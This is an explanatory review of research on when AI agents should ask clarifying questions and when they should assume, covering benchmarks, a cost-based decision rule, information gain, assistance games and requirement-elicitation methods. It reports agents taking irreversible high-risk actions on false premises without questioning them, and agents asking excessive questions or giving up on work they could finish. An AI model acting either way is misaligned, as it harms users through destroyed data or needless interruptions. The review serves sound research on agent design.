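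Guessing is more serious when an action is hard to undo. Suppose a user tells an agent that a folder is backed up and can be deleted, but no backup exists. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted similar false assumptions, as well as missing values, in operating-system and database tasks. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2. In over 70% of these cases, the agents took a high-risk action without first effectively questioning the instruction or declining it.

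Letting agents ask questions improved their success on these tasks but reduced it on tasks where they worked through online services. Some agents that had switched to conversation stopped following the strict format the services require, and others gave up when they could have carried on alone.

An agent that searches the web can fail even when it doesn't guess, by searching for an answer that only the user has. For example, a question may describe a film in words that fit two versions. More searching will turn up more about both films but not which one the user had in mind. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, each with one to three such ambiguities. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly when the instructions didn't mention that a question might be ambiguous.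 Agents that kept searching when they should have asked often did worse than agents that guessed.

When the models in DiscoBench did ask, they usually asked about the right thing. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of them were sound. *AmbiBench* (2026) reports that agents that operate a phone also rarely ask questions, but ask well-formed ones when they do. This suggests that models struggle mainly to recognise when to ask, and have less trouble wording the question.

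Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was the newest Claude model in *Ambig-SWE*. DiscoBench covers later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers have released stronger ones since. There are some signs of progress. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the stripped issues, compared with 81% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. But a reminder that questions might be ambiguous still helped the newer models in DiscoBench, raising average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with valid results in both settings. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the reminder but got about the same number of final answers right.

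### When the default is right

AI systems guess correctly more often than these tests suggest. Most households probably budget by calendar month, and if a system asked about everything it didn't know, most of the answers would match what it would have assumed.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts that developers had published, and others from a model that brainstormed possible failures or looked for errors in sample outputs. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people judged it important. Each prompt stated ten of the twenty requirements for its job, and automatic checks tested the output against all twenty.

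Each case combined one unstated requirement, one prompt and one model. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a short summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A model would therefore probably give the household's workbook clear headings without being told to, but might well leave out the insurance bill that comes once a year.

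The 41.1% isn't the share of whole requests that turn out well, because a user may need the result to meet many unstated requirements at once. If a workbook has ten of them, and the system has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, the chance that it meets all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A system can thus guess very well on each point and still get one or two wrong for most users. Much then depends on how easily those users can correct the mistakes.

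#### Defaults change between versions

Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour about the same or improved it. But accuracy fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's update from the May 2024 version to the August version made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

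A couple who want one workbook will hardly notice such changes. The changes matter more to a company that sends a model the same prompt thousands of times a day, which is the situation Yang and colleagues had in mind. Regular users may be somewhere in between. They learn from experience what they can leave out, and a new version can change that.

#### Stating everything has a cost too

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, so putting every requirement in the prompt is an imperfect remedy. On average, models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also did worse on others that had no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81.3%. These models date from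 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best set of requirements to state. The prompts it chose raised Llama's average by 3.8% and were 41–45% shorter, largely because they could leave out things the model did anyway. Developers seem poor at choosing these requirements themselves, because the models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' own prompts even when nobody stated them.

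This evidence supports leaving some details out of a request if somebody has checked what the model does by default. A couple asking for their first workbook haven't checked and can't easily do so. Even when a default suits most people, it fails the same minority every time.

### Whether the tests exaggerate the problem

People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and a capable system can often guess it. Researchers who build a test by deleting details instead remove information that the task needs. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that it became unsolvable. They found that issues that were vague to begin with kept more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem than these summaries did. The reviewers for *ClarEval* likewise checked that each task was impossible to solve without making assumptions. A low score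 on such tasks measures how badly guessing fails when the missing detail matters, but gives little evidence of how often it matters in ordinary use.

Removing less information still lowers success rates considerably. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed one to three kinds of information from each issue, such as the error message or the expected behaviour. They ran an agent on 700 of these versions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues. Some real issues are as bare as the artificial ones. One in the original SWE-bench collection contains little more than a statement that the software needs ASCII printing for singularity functions.

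Li and colleagues had two experts rate how natural 50 of their vague requests sounded. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, and a request can sound natural without being common. The tests here therefore can't establish how often people lose out because an AI system didn't ask. That would take a random sample of ordinary requests, with the people who made them judging whether a silent default had gone wrong and whether they cared.

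They may also exaggerate how much asking would help. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that real users may be less cooperative than its simulated user, which answers immediately from a complete description. Bao and colleagues gave each simulated user one of five temperaments. Agents succeeded about 57% of the time with "avoidant" users, who are reluctant to give details, and more than 67% of the time with "rational" or "spontaneous" ones.

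## When a system should ask and when it should assume

Answering a question takes some effort, even if the user is happy to do it. A wrong guess causes the user more trouble, but guesses are only wrong some of the time. To choose between asking and guessing, an AI system can measure both kinds of inconvenience in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

### Weighing a question against a guess

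Suppose the system has a best guess about some detail of the household budget. Let

- *p* be the chance that the guess is wrong
- *C* be the cost of that error, including rework and anything lost for good
- *r* be the chance that the user's answer settles the matter
- *q* be the cost of asking

If the system goes ahead with its guess, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If it asks, the couple pay *q* for certain. There is also a chance of 1 − *r* that their answer doesn't help, in which case the system falls back on its guess, which is as likely to be wrong as before. The expected costs are therefore

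assume: *pC*
ask: *q* + (1 − *r*)*pC*

Asking is cheaper when the second line is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*r* × *p* × *C* > *q*

The table below uses invented numbers for three questions about the budget. In each case the couple know the answer (*r* = 1) and take three minutes to give it (*q* = 3).

| Question | Chance the guess is wrong (*p*) | Cost of the error in minutes (*C*) | *p* × *C* | Cheaper choice |
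| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you budget by calendar month or from payday to payday? | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | Ask |
| What colour should the chart be? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Assume |
| May I overwrite last year's file? | 0.05 | 600 | 30 | Ask |

The question about overwriting is worth the most, even though the system is 95% sure that the couple wouldn't mind. If it is wrong, they will need ten hours to rebuild their records. The break-even chance of error is *q*/(*rC*), or 3/600, so the system should overwrite the file without asking only if it is more than 99.5% sure. The colour isn't worth asking about, however unsure the system is, because changing it takes less time than answering a question.

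The value of *r* depends on why the detail is missing. The couple know when they get paid, but they haven't decided how to treat personal spending. Suppose a guess about personal spending has a 40% chance of being wrong and an error takes 20 minutes to fix, so *p* × *C* is 8 minutes. If an open question has a 20% chance of producing a decision, it is worth 1.6 minutes, so the system should carry on without asking. If a question that offers a concrete option has a 50% chance, it is worth 4 minutes, which just justifies the interruption.

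The rule also explains why an agent should ask some questions that a chat assistant can skip. In a chat, the couple can correct a wrong budget period in half a minute, so asking about it saves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 minutes on average. The uncertainty is the same as in the table, but an agent's user loses 120 times as much time to the error.

### Making a guess safer

An agent can often use a little computation to lower its chance of error instead of interrupting the user with a question. If it opens the couple's file from last year and finds that every sheet starts on the 25th, it can switch its guess to paydays, and the chance of error might fall from 30% to 2%. Asking would then save only 1.2 minutes on average.

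The agent can also make its mistakes easier to fix. If it copies last year's file before changing it, the couple can restore the file in perhaps two minutes, and the value of asking about overwriting drops from 30 minutes to 0.1. Telling the couple about a guess can also help. If they read "I'm using calendar months" after the agent has built one sheet, they can correct it in a fraction of the time it would take to redo twelve. This works only if they read the note in time, so it does little for a couple who leave the agent running overnight.

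The rule's weakness is that the system has to estimate these numbers. If it puts the chance of a wrong budget period at 1% when it is really 30%, it will calculate that asking is worth only 0.6 minutes, so it will guess. An agent that hasn't noticed the choice behaves as if *p* were zero. The harm from an error may be even harder to estimate, because an agent couldn't learn from last year's file that the couple need it for a tax return.

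### Information gain

Some researchers rank questions by *information gain*, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It requires no estimate of what an error would cost. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. If the answer settles the matter completely, nothing remains afterwards, and the gain equals the entropy at the start.

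Suppose the chart is equally likely to be blue or green. Asking about the colour then yields 1 bit of information. Asking about the budget period, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, yields about 0.88 bits, and asking about overwriting the old file, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, yields about 0.29 bits. This ranking is the reverse of the one in the table. The colour question yields more than three times as much information as the overwriting question, but the overwriting question saves sixty times as much time.

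Offering more colours makes the mismatch worse. With eight equally likely colours, the answer would provide 3 bits of information, and the couple could still change the colour in a minute. Entropy depends only on how likely each possibility is, so a system that uses it to choose questions will favour those whose answers are hard to predict, whether or not the answers matter.

Information gain is a better guide when every wrong guess would do about the same harm. This is true of many tests of AI agents, where the agent either passes or fails a task and any missing detail can make it fail. Information gain can also rule out a question whatever the stakes, because the gain is zero if the system is already certain of the answer.

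### The assistance game

The cost rule helps only a system whose own score depends on the couple's costs, and a coding agent's score in training usually doesn't. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a setting in which a machine's score does. Researchers now generally call this setting an *assistance game*.

The game has two players, a person and a machine, who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on what both of them do and on a quantity θ, which stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine has a formula for the payoff and a probability for each value θ might take, so it has to choose actions that do well on average across those values. It can also learn about θ from what the person does.

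In the budget example, θ might be "calendar months" with probability 0.7 and "payday to payday" with probability 0.3. If the machine builds calendar months without asking, the expected payoff for both players is −18 minutes. If it asks first, the payoff is −3. The machine asks because asking has the higher payoff, so it doesn't need a separate rule in favour of questions. The person's answer is valuable to the machine because the machine is uncertain about the goal. If it were certain, asking would only waste three minutes.

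Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that the person may do better by teaching the machine than by just performing the task well. Suppose the couple want to show the machine how they budget. It would learn more from a month with a new bicycle and the annual insurance bill than from a quiet month, even though the quiet month would be the easiest example to give.

The game assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it, so it is a better model of someone who forgot to mention something than of someone who hasn't made up their mind, like the couple on personal spending. The machine must also start by giving the truth some probability. If it gives no probability to a household budgeting from payday to payday, it won't ask about it.

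### Training a model to ask informative questions

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses information gain as a training reward. The researchers used τ-Bench, a test in which an agent looks up and changes records to handle requests from a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. The customer's first message is vague. After each action the agent takes, a separate model, the clarifier, reads the result and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

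Calculating the expected gain exactly would mean considering every goal the customer might have and every answer they might give. Deng and colleagues instead use the customer's true goal, which they know during training. Let *G* be a written description of that goal, *L* its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. The reward is

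R = (1/*L*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

where P is the probability that the clarifier assigns to the description. A question earns a positive reward if the description becomes more probable after the answer. Saying nothing earns zero. An irrelevant exchange can earn a negative reward, because it adds distracting text and makes the true goal harder to predict.

If the simulated customer revealed everything when asked "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask vague questions. Deng and colleagues therefore wrote a customer that gives details only in reply to a specific and relevant question. They trained a small clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 conversations with the shop, then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model, as the agent.

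| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B without this training | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward from a model that judged question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the information-gain reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, without this training | 19.1% | 17.0% | 3.9 |
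| None, but the agent received the full goal at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, and the agent completed slightly more tasks with its help. The clarifier whose questions a judge had rated highly did well on the shop tasks but badly on the airline tasks, which suggests that questions can sound good without being useful.

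The differences in success are small, though. One airline task accounts for two percentage points in a single run, and these figures average three runs. Deng and colleagues take the trained clarifier's lead over the full-goal condition on airline tasks (17.3% against 16%) as evidence that agents handle details better when they arrive gradually, but that lead is less than one task per run. The last row of the table shows that even with the full goal, the agent failed at least four tasks in five, so missing information accounted for only a small part of its failures.

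Results with other agents are more encouraging. Across five agents, the average success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier and 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps in total. With an untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B, the average was 23.0%, and it asked 2.6 questions per task. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the agent, success rates were almost the same with the trained and untrained clarifiers (39.7% and 39.6%), but the trained one asked about a quarter as many questions. The clearest benefit of training is therefore that the clarifier asks fewer questions.

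This reward doesn't account for how serious an error would be or how much of the user's time a question takes. If the goal description mentions both a chart colour and last year's file, the clarifier gets the same reward for making either phrase more predictable. That may do little harm in τ-Bench, where most details in the goal affect whether the task succeeds. In a household budget, it could lead the clarifier to ask about the chart colour.

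### Separating the search for gaps from the coding

A coding agent has to track files, edits and test results while watching for things the user forgot to say. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) give these jobs to different agents. The main agent explores and edits the code, while an intent agent follows the history of the work and judges whether something is missing that only the user could supply.

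They tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified from which they had removed details, much like the one in *Ambig-SWE*. *Ambig-SWE* told agents in its main experiment that they had to ask, while Edwards and Schuster let the system decide whether to. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, the two-agent system solved 69.40% of the issues, and a single agent that did both jobs solved 61.20%. Vaughan (2026), in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, a blog article on the study, reports that an agent that had the incomplete issue and couldn't ask solved 54.80%, and one that had the full issue solved 70.40%. A summary on the paper's Hugging Face page gives 70.80% for the agent with the full issue.

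By Vaughan's figures, the silent agent scored 15.6 percentage points lower when details were missing. The two-agent system recovered 14.6 of those points, or 94%, and the single agent recovered 41%. This is a large effect, though some of it may come from having a second model look at the work, whatever its instructions.

The system also seems to have asked about the right issues. According to Vaughan, it asked about 68.8% of the 500 issues, or 344. It solved 120 of the 156 it didn't ask about, and the silent agent solved 121 of them, so not asking hardly hurt its results there. The silent agent must have solved 153 of the other 344, while the two-agent system solved 227.

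We can use these counts to apply the cost rule to the system as a whole. The system asked an average of 3.06 questions on each issue where it asked any, or roughly 1,050 in total, and solved 74 more of those issues than the silent agent. That is about 14 questions for each extra solution. If a question takes three minutes of a developer's time, as in the budget example, asking saves time overall when a failed fix wastes more than about 43 minutes. Failed fixes to many software problems would waste more than that, but a failed fix to a trivial one might not.

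A late question prevents less wasted work than an early one, because the agent may already have done much of the task on a wrong assumption. Vaughan reports that the two-agent system asked 41.8% of its questions early in the work and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late. But an agent can't ask everything at the start, since some gaps become visible only once it has read the code.

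#### A harder test of the same method

*Ask or Assume?* does less well when the missing details are subtler, such as how a program should treat unusual inputs or format its output. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested it on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that lists the questions each task calls for. They used 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, and let each system ask up to five questions per task.

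The table averages each method's results across four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini). *Precision* is the share of a system's questions that matched a listed question and weren't repeats, and *recall* is the share of listed questions that the system asked. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
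| Prompting the model to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Adding an intent agent helped identify a few more of the necessary questions, but it also increased the share of unnecessary ones. The test scores only the questions, not whether the finished program works, so this result doesn't contradict the 69.40%. It suggests that the intent agent's success depends on gaps being fairly obvious. Fang and colleagues also ran the models with little reasoning, which may have limited how well every method did.

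ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, writes several programs from the same request and asks a question if they behave differently. The programs may differ only because one has a bug, which helps explain why ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA starts from a possible question instead. It writes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. An answer's output counts only if at least two of its three programs agree. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different outputs on some input.

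This is a practical way to check whether a question could matter, and it uses computation instead of the user's time. When Fang and colleagues removed the check from the GPT-5-mini version, precision fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, although recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%. Precision fell more, to 26.5%, when they instead removed the check that discards questions the request already answers.

CONTRA still doesn't measure how much a question matters. Two programs count as behaving differently whether they draw charts in different colours or only one of them deletes a file. It also missed 62% of the listed questions on average, and more than half of the questions it asked weren't on the list. Some of these may have been reasonable questions that the people who compiled the list didn't think of.

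### The rules developers set

OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidance on when their models should ask. Parts of the guidance correspond to terms in the cost rule, though neither company gives a formula.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, which amounts to estimating *C* before acting.

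However, OpenAI doesn't want its models to ask about everything. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling the effects of its actions. This includes avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises, keeping actions in proportion to the task, and preferring approaches the user can undo. The agent has to balance these precautions against finishing the task quickly and well. Copying last year's file before editing it would fit this guidance.

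OpenAI also counts respecting "scopes of autonomy", or what an agent may do without checking with the user, among the skills that agents will increasingly need. The couple might tell the agent that it can create files in the budget folder but not change existing ones. The agent then wouldn't have to ask about every file.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the Model Spec made the instruction to "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" a guideline. Guidelines are the easiest rules to override. A model may set one aside because of the context or the user's history, without an explicit instruction. If the couple have answered the last three questions with "whatever you think", the model could reasonably ask fewer questions.

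OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, which would be relevant if a user wrongly believed that a folder had a backup, but list no specific change to the rule on clarifying questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so these rules describe an aim more than a measured result.

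Anthropic puts more emphasis on pausing. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training that places Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for stopping instead of assuming. The constitution Anthropic uses in training also favours raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed. But Anthropic also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

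Rewarding pauses in ambiguous situations could teach a model either to recognise ambiguity or just to pause more often. To find out which it had learned, a developer would need to test the model on clear requests as well, as *Ambig-SWE* did.

Anthropic cites its own research on how people use agents as an indication of the training's effect. On complex tasks, Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt Claude only slightly more often. An agent that asks when it is unsure should behave this way. But this is weak evidence that the training caused the behavior, because the research compares kinds of task, not models with and without the training. Complex tasks offer more occasions for questions, so an untrained model might also check in more often on them.

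The interruption rate is also hard to interpret. Users may have had little reason to interrupt because Claude asked at the right moments. Or they may have been doing something else while a long task ran, and discovered its wrong assumptions only at the end. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by measuring how often users redirected Claude when it checked in, and how much work they redid afterwards.

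### The cost of asking too often

In the budget example, a question about chart colour takes the couple three minutes and saves them half a minute of corrections on average. Forty questions like it would take two hours and save about 20 minutes. An agent can reduce the time lost by grouping questions. If two of the three minutes go on switching away from other work and back, a second question in the same message adds only one minute. That is still more than the half minute a question about colour saves, so it isn't worth asking.

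Extra questions can also make the agent's work worse. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions their clarifier could ask, the average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as they raised the limit further. They think the extra text in the conversation distracted the agent. The average number of steps rose from 24.2 without questions to 26.5 with a limit of six, fell to 23.6 with a limit of 16, and rose to 25.1 beyond that.

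Vaughan reports that in Edwards and Schuster's study, Kimi K2.6, a model with published weights, asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.71 questions per task. Its two-agent system solved 69.40% of the issues, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which asked far fewer questions. Kimi may have needed more help than Claude, so its extra questions may have been useful, but a developer who had to answer them would probably prefer Claude. Pu and colleagues found that asking too much, asking poor questions and misreading answers were among the failures that varied most between the models they tested.

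Users may also tune out requests for approval, as Anthropic observes people sometimes do when an agent asks before each of dozens of actions. In the cost rule, this lowers *r*, the chance that an answer settles anything. Suppose the couple have approved forty harmless actions and now click "yes" without reading. When the agent asks whether it may overwrite last year's file, there might be only a 5% chance that they think before answering. The value of the question falls from 30 minutes to 1.5, which is less than the time lost by asking, although the couple are just as likely to want the file. The agent can then protect them only by leaving the file alone or copying it first.

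## Ways to draw out and write down requirements

When an AI system notices a gap in a request and decides that filling it is worth the user's time, it can interview the user, infer requirements from what the user has already said, show examples or drafts, or write down what it thinks the user wants and ask for corrections. These are all methods of *elicitation*, which means getting people to reveal or form requirements.

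| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | A short request and the user's answers | A list of requirements | Details the user knows but forgot to mention | Nobody raises the topic |
| Inference | Earlier conversations and files | Proposed requirements, with the passages behind them | Needs the user has described without asking for anything | The proposals are plausible but unwanted |
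| Examples and drafts | Two or more concrete options | A choice or a complaint | Details the user can recognise but not describe, or hasn't decided | The user settles for what they see first |
| Written statement | A rough request in the user's own words | A statement the user has corrected | Forgotten details, and decisions the user has put off | The user approves a mistake |

### Interviewing the user

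A *clarifying question* is about which of several meanings the user intends, such as whether "budget" means a record of spending or a set of limits. A *probing question* brings up something the user hasn't mentioned, such as bills that come once a year.

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models conduct such interviews. It starts with full descriptions of 101 websites. Three doctoral students cut each description down to a short request, such as one for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, and listed the requirements the request left out. The lists contain 632 requirements, about six per website. A simulated user holds the list and reveals an item only when a question bears on it. The interviewing model can ask up to 20 questions, one at a time.

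To check the simulated user, the researchers replayed 33 real interviews and replaced the human answers with simulated ones. The simulated user gave away something the person had held back about 8% of the time, and held back something the person had revealed about 13% of the time.

The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13%, although it used almost all of its 20 questions every time. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six questions and found 8%. When told to reason before each question, the models found relevant topics sooner but often found no more of them overall. DeepSeek's share dropped to 19%, probably because it stopped after about six questions instead of eleven.

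The models mostly asked probing questions, which uncovered requirements more often than clarifying questions did. For DeepSeek, the rates were about 47% and 5%. This is weak evidence against clarifying questions, because the model that scored the interviews was told to check probing questions against the list of requirements but was not told to do the same for clarifying questions. The counts are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.2 averaged 20 turns per website across 101 websites, or about 2,000 questions, but the breakdown by type contains only 437.

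DeepSeek found nearly half of the requirements about how a site works and what it contains, but only 1% of those about visual style. The other models did no better on style. Jin and colleagues see this as a serious weakness, but a system could reasonably leave many style choices to a default, and the test gives a background colour the same weight as how a search works.

#### A stored map of topics

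Experienced interviewers have a mental checklist of topics to cover. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, gave a model a written checklist arranged as a tree. Experts chose interaction, content and style as the top level. A model then read descriptions of other websites and added functions such as search. Under each function, it added the details to settle, such as filters and sorting rules. Each detail has a question attached.

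The resulting system, OntoAgent, begins by ranking the branches of the tree by how closely they match the user's request. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details again using the answers so far. If the user says the site doesn't need a login, OntoAgent drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions on a top-level topic, it asks whether the user has anything to add, and drops the topic if not.

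The researchers added these parts one at a time and ran each version on the same 101 websites.

| Version | Unstated requirements found |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 13% |
| With the map of topics | 41% |
| With branches ranked at the start | 58% |
| With details ranked again before each question | 64% |
| With rejected topics dropped | 69% |

The best rival method, which reminds the model of mistakes that interviewers commonly make, found 52%. OntoAgent's biggest lead was on style, where it found 55% of the requirements and the rival found 17%. For this task, a good checklist mattered more than the choice of model. OntoAgent found between 55% and 68% with six other models, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8% on its own but 63% with the map.

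However, the map had an advantage in this test. Its top level has the same three categories that the test uses to sort requirements, and it was built from descriptions in the same collection as the test websites, though not from the test websites themselves. A map built from other households' budgets would probably include annual bills and joint accounts, but it might have no entry for a partner who only opens files on a phone.

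Six students also tried OntoAgent and three rivals, playing a client from a hair salon or a ski resort. They rated OntoAgent 5.87 out of 7 for drawing out requirements, and the best rival 5.11. But they had a written description of their role to draw on when answering questions. An interview is less useful when the partner who keeps the budget can only answer "not too much", or when the couple have never discussed the subject.

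### Inferring requirements from what people have said

People often describe a problem without asking anyone to solve it. One partner might mention that they spend every Sunday evening copying card payments into the budget file. A system with access to this remark could propose importing the payments automatically.

Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They used transcripts of twelve interviews, of about an hour each, in which staff described how they monitor and respond to attacks. Their system, LENS, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It first extracts the requirements that people stated outright. It then rereads the transcripts with a list of the company's software tools and infers *latent requirements*, which the researchers define as plausible opportunities for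 software that nobody asked for.

In one interview, someone asked for information about analysts' performance to be collected in one place. LENS inferred two further requirements: software to draft notes for one-to-one meetings, and software to transcribe and assess recorded calls. Each comes with a reason, a suggested tool and the transcript passage that prompted it, so readers can check its source.

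In the first step, LENS found every stated requirement at the best of four settings for the model's randomness, but 27% of what it extracted wasn't a stated requirement. About two thirds of the errors occurred when people mentioned doing something by hand and LENS treated that as a request to automate it. The partner who copies payments on Sunday evenings may like doing it, because that is when they notice what the household has spent.

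LENS inferred 104 latent requirements, over six times the number that people had stated. Two experts from the company each spent four to five hours judging whether the inferred requirements would save time compared with doing the work by hand. On average, they expected 75% to save at least a moderate amount. They agreed less on the details. One expected high savings from 27% of the requirements and the other from 57%, and they agreed only moderately on whether a given requirement would save time.

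In about half of their comments, the experts complained of missing technical detail. In others, they pointed out that a proposal depended on access to certain data, or that the suggested tool couldn't do the job. In a few, they said ordinary software would do the job better than AI.

Sivakumar and colleagues recommend treating the proposals as material for the next conversation, not as finished requirements. This is sensible because the experts judged whether a proposal would save time, not whether the people interviewed wanted it. A team leader might prefer to listen to calls in person even if a machine could do it in seconds. A latent requirement is only a suggestion until someone who will use the result accepts it. It may still be valuable, especially to people who have put up with a chore for so long that they no longer see it as a problem.

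### Showing examples and drafts

Examples are useful when people can judge particular cases but can't state the rule they are following. Suppose the couple can't say what counts as household spending. The system could write down some possible rules:

- anything paid for from the joint account
- anything that both partners use
- anything either partner would have to replace if it broke

It can then look for purchases that count under some rules but not others. A bicycle that only one partner rides, paid for from the joint account, counts under the first rule but not the second. The weekly groceries count under both, so asking about them wouldn't help to choose between those two rules. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining rules, so *n* answers can separate at most 2ⁿ rules. To separate eight rules, it would need to ask about at least three purchases.

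The couple never have to put a rule into words, and a specific purchase may make them discuss a question they had avoided. But the method can only choose among the rules the system thought of. If the couple's real rule is "whatever we agreed on beforehand", their answers may look inconsistent. Their answers may also be inconsistent because they are working out their view as they go, as people did in Slovic's experiments on preferences.

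A draft tests many requirements at once. If two drafts differ only in one respect, such as the number of categories, the couple's choice shows which version of it they prefer. If one draft also has larger type and a chart, their choice doesn't show whether they preferred its categories. A single draft takes less work, but even if the couple don't complain about it, they might still have preferred an alternative.

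This approach seems better suited to visual style than an interview is. OntoAgent did well on style by asking about it, but its simulated user had a written list of style preferences. A real client asked "What visual style would you like?" may well say "clean and modern", which gives the system little new information.

### Writing a statement for the user to correct

Correcting a description is often easier than writing one. Software teams commonly record requirements as *user stories*, in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". The couple might write, "As a couple with a joint account, we want to see how much is left so that we don't run short." A model might change "how much is left" to "how much is left after the bills due before the next payday, including annual ones", and the couple can see at once whether this is what they meant.

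Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, tested this with 26 students and professionals in Germany. Each participant wrote five user stories for a new programming environment, which is software for writing and testing code. GPT-4o revised the stories using details such as the participant's age and work experience, and each participant compared the revisions with their originals.

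People generally rated the revisions as clearer, better reasoned and closer to what they had meant. For 43% of the 130 stories, they said the revision added something important they had left out. For 35%, it helped them understand their own requirement. They found factual or logical errors in seven revisions (5%).

The ten more experienced people found six of the errors in their 50 revisions, while the 16 less experienced people found one in their 80. The researchers think the more experienced people probably noticed more of the model's mistakes, though the model may instead have made more mistakes on their stories. If they did notice more, the people who most need help with wording are also the most likely to approve a mistake.

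The 43% figure also doesn't show that people already had these wishes and forgot to mention them. Some may have decided that a detail was important only when they read it. Participants knew an AI system had written the revisions, and nobody built software from either version, so the results measure only how good the statements seemed to the people who had asked for them.

#### Acceptance tests

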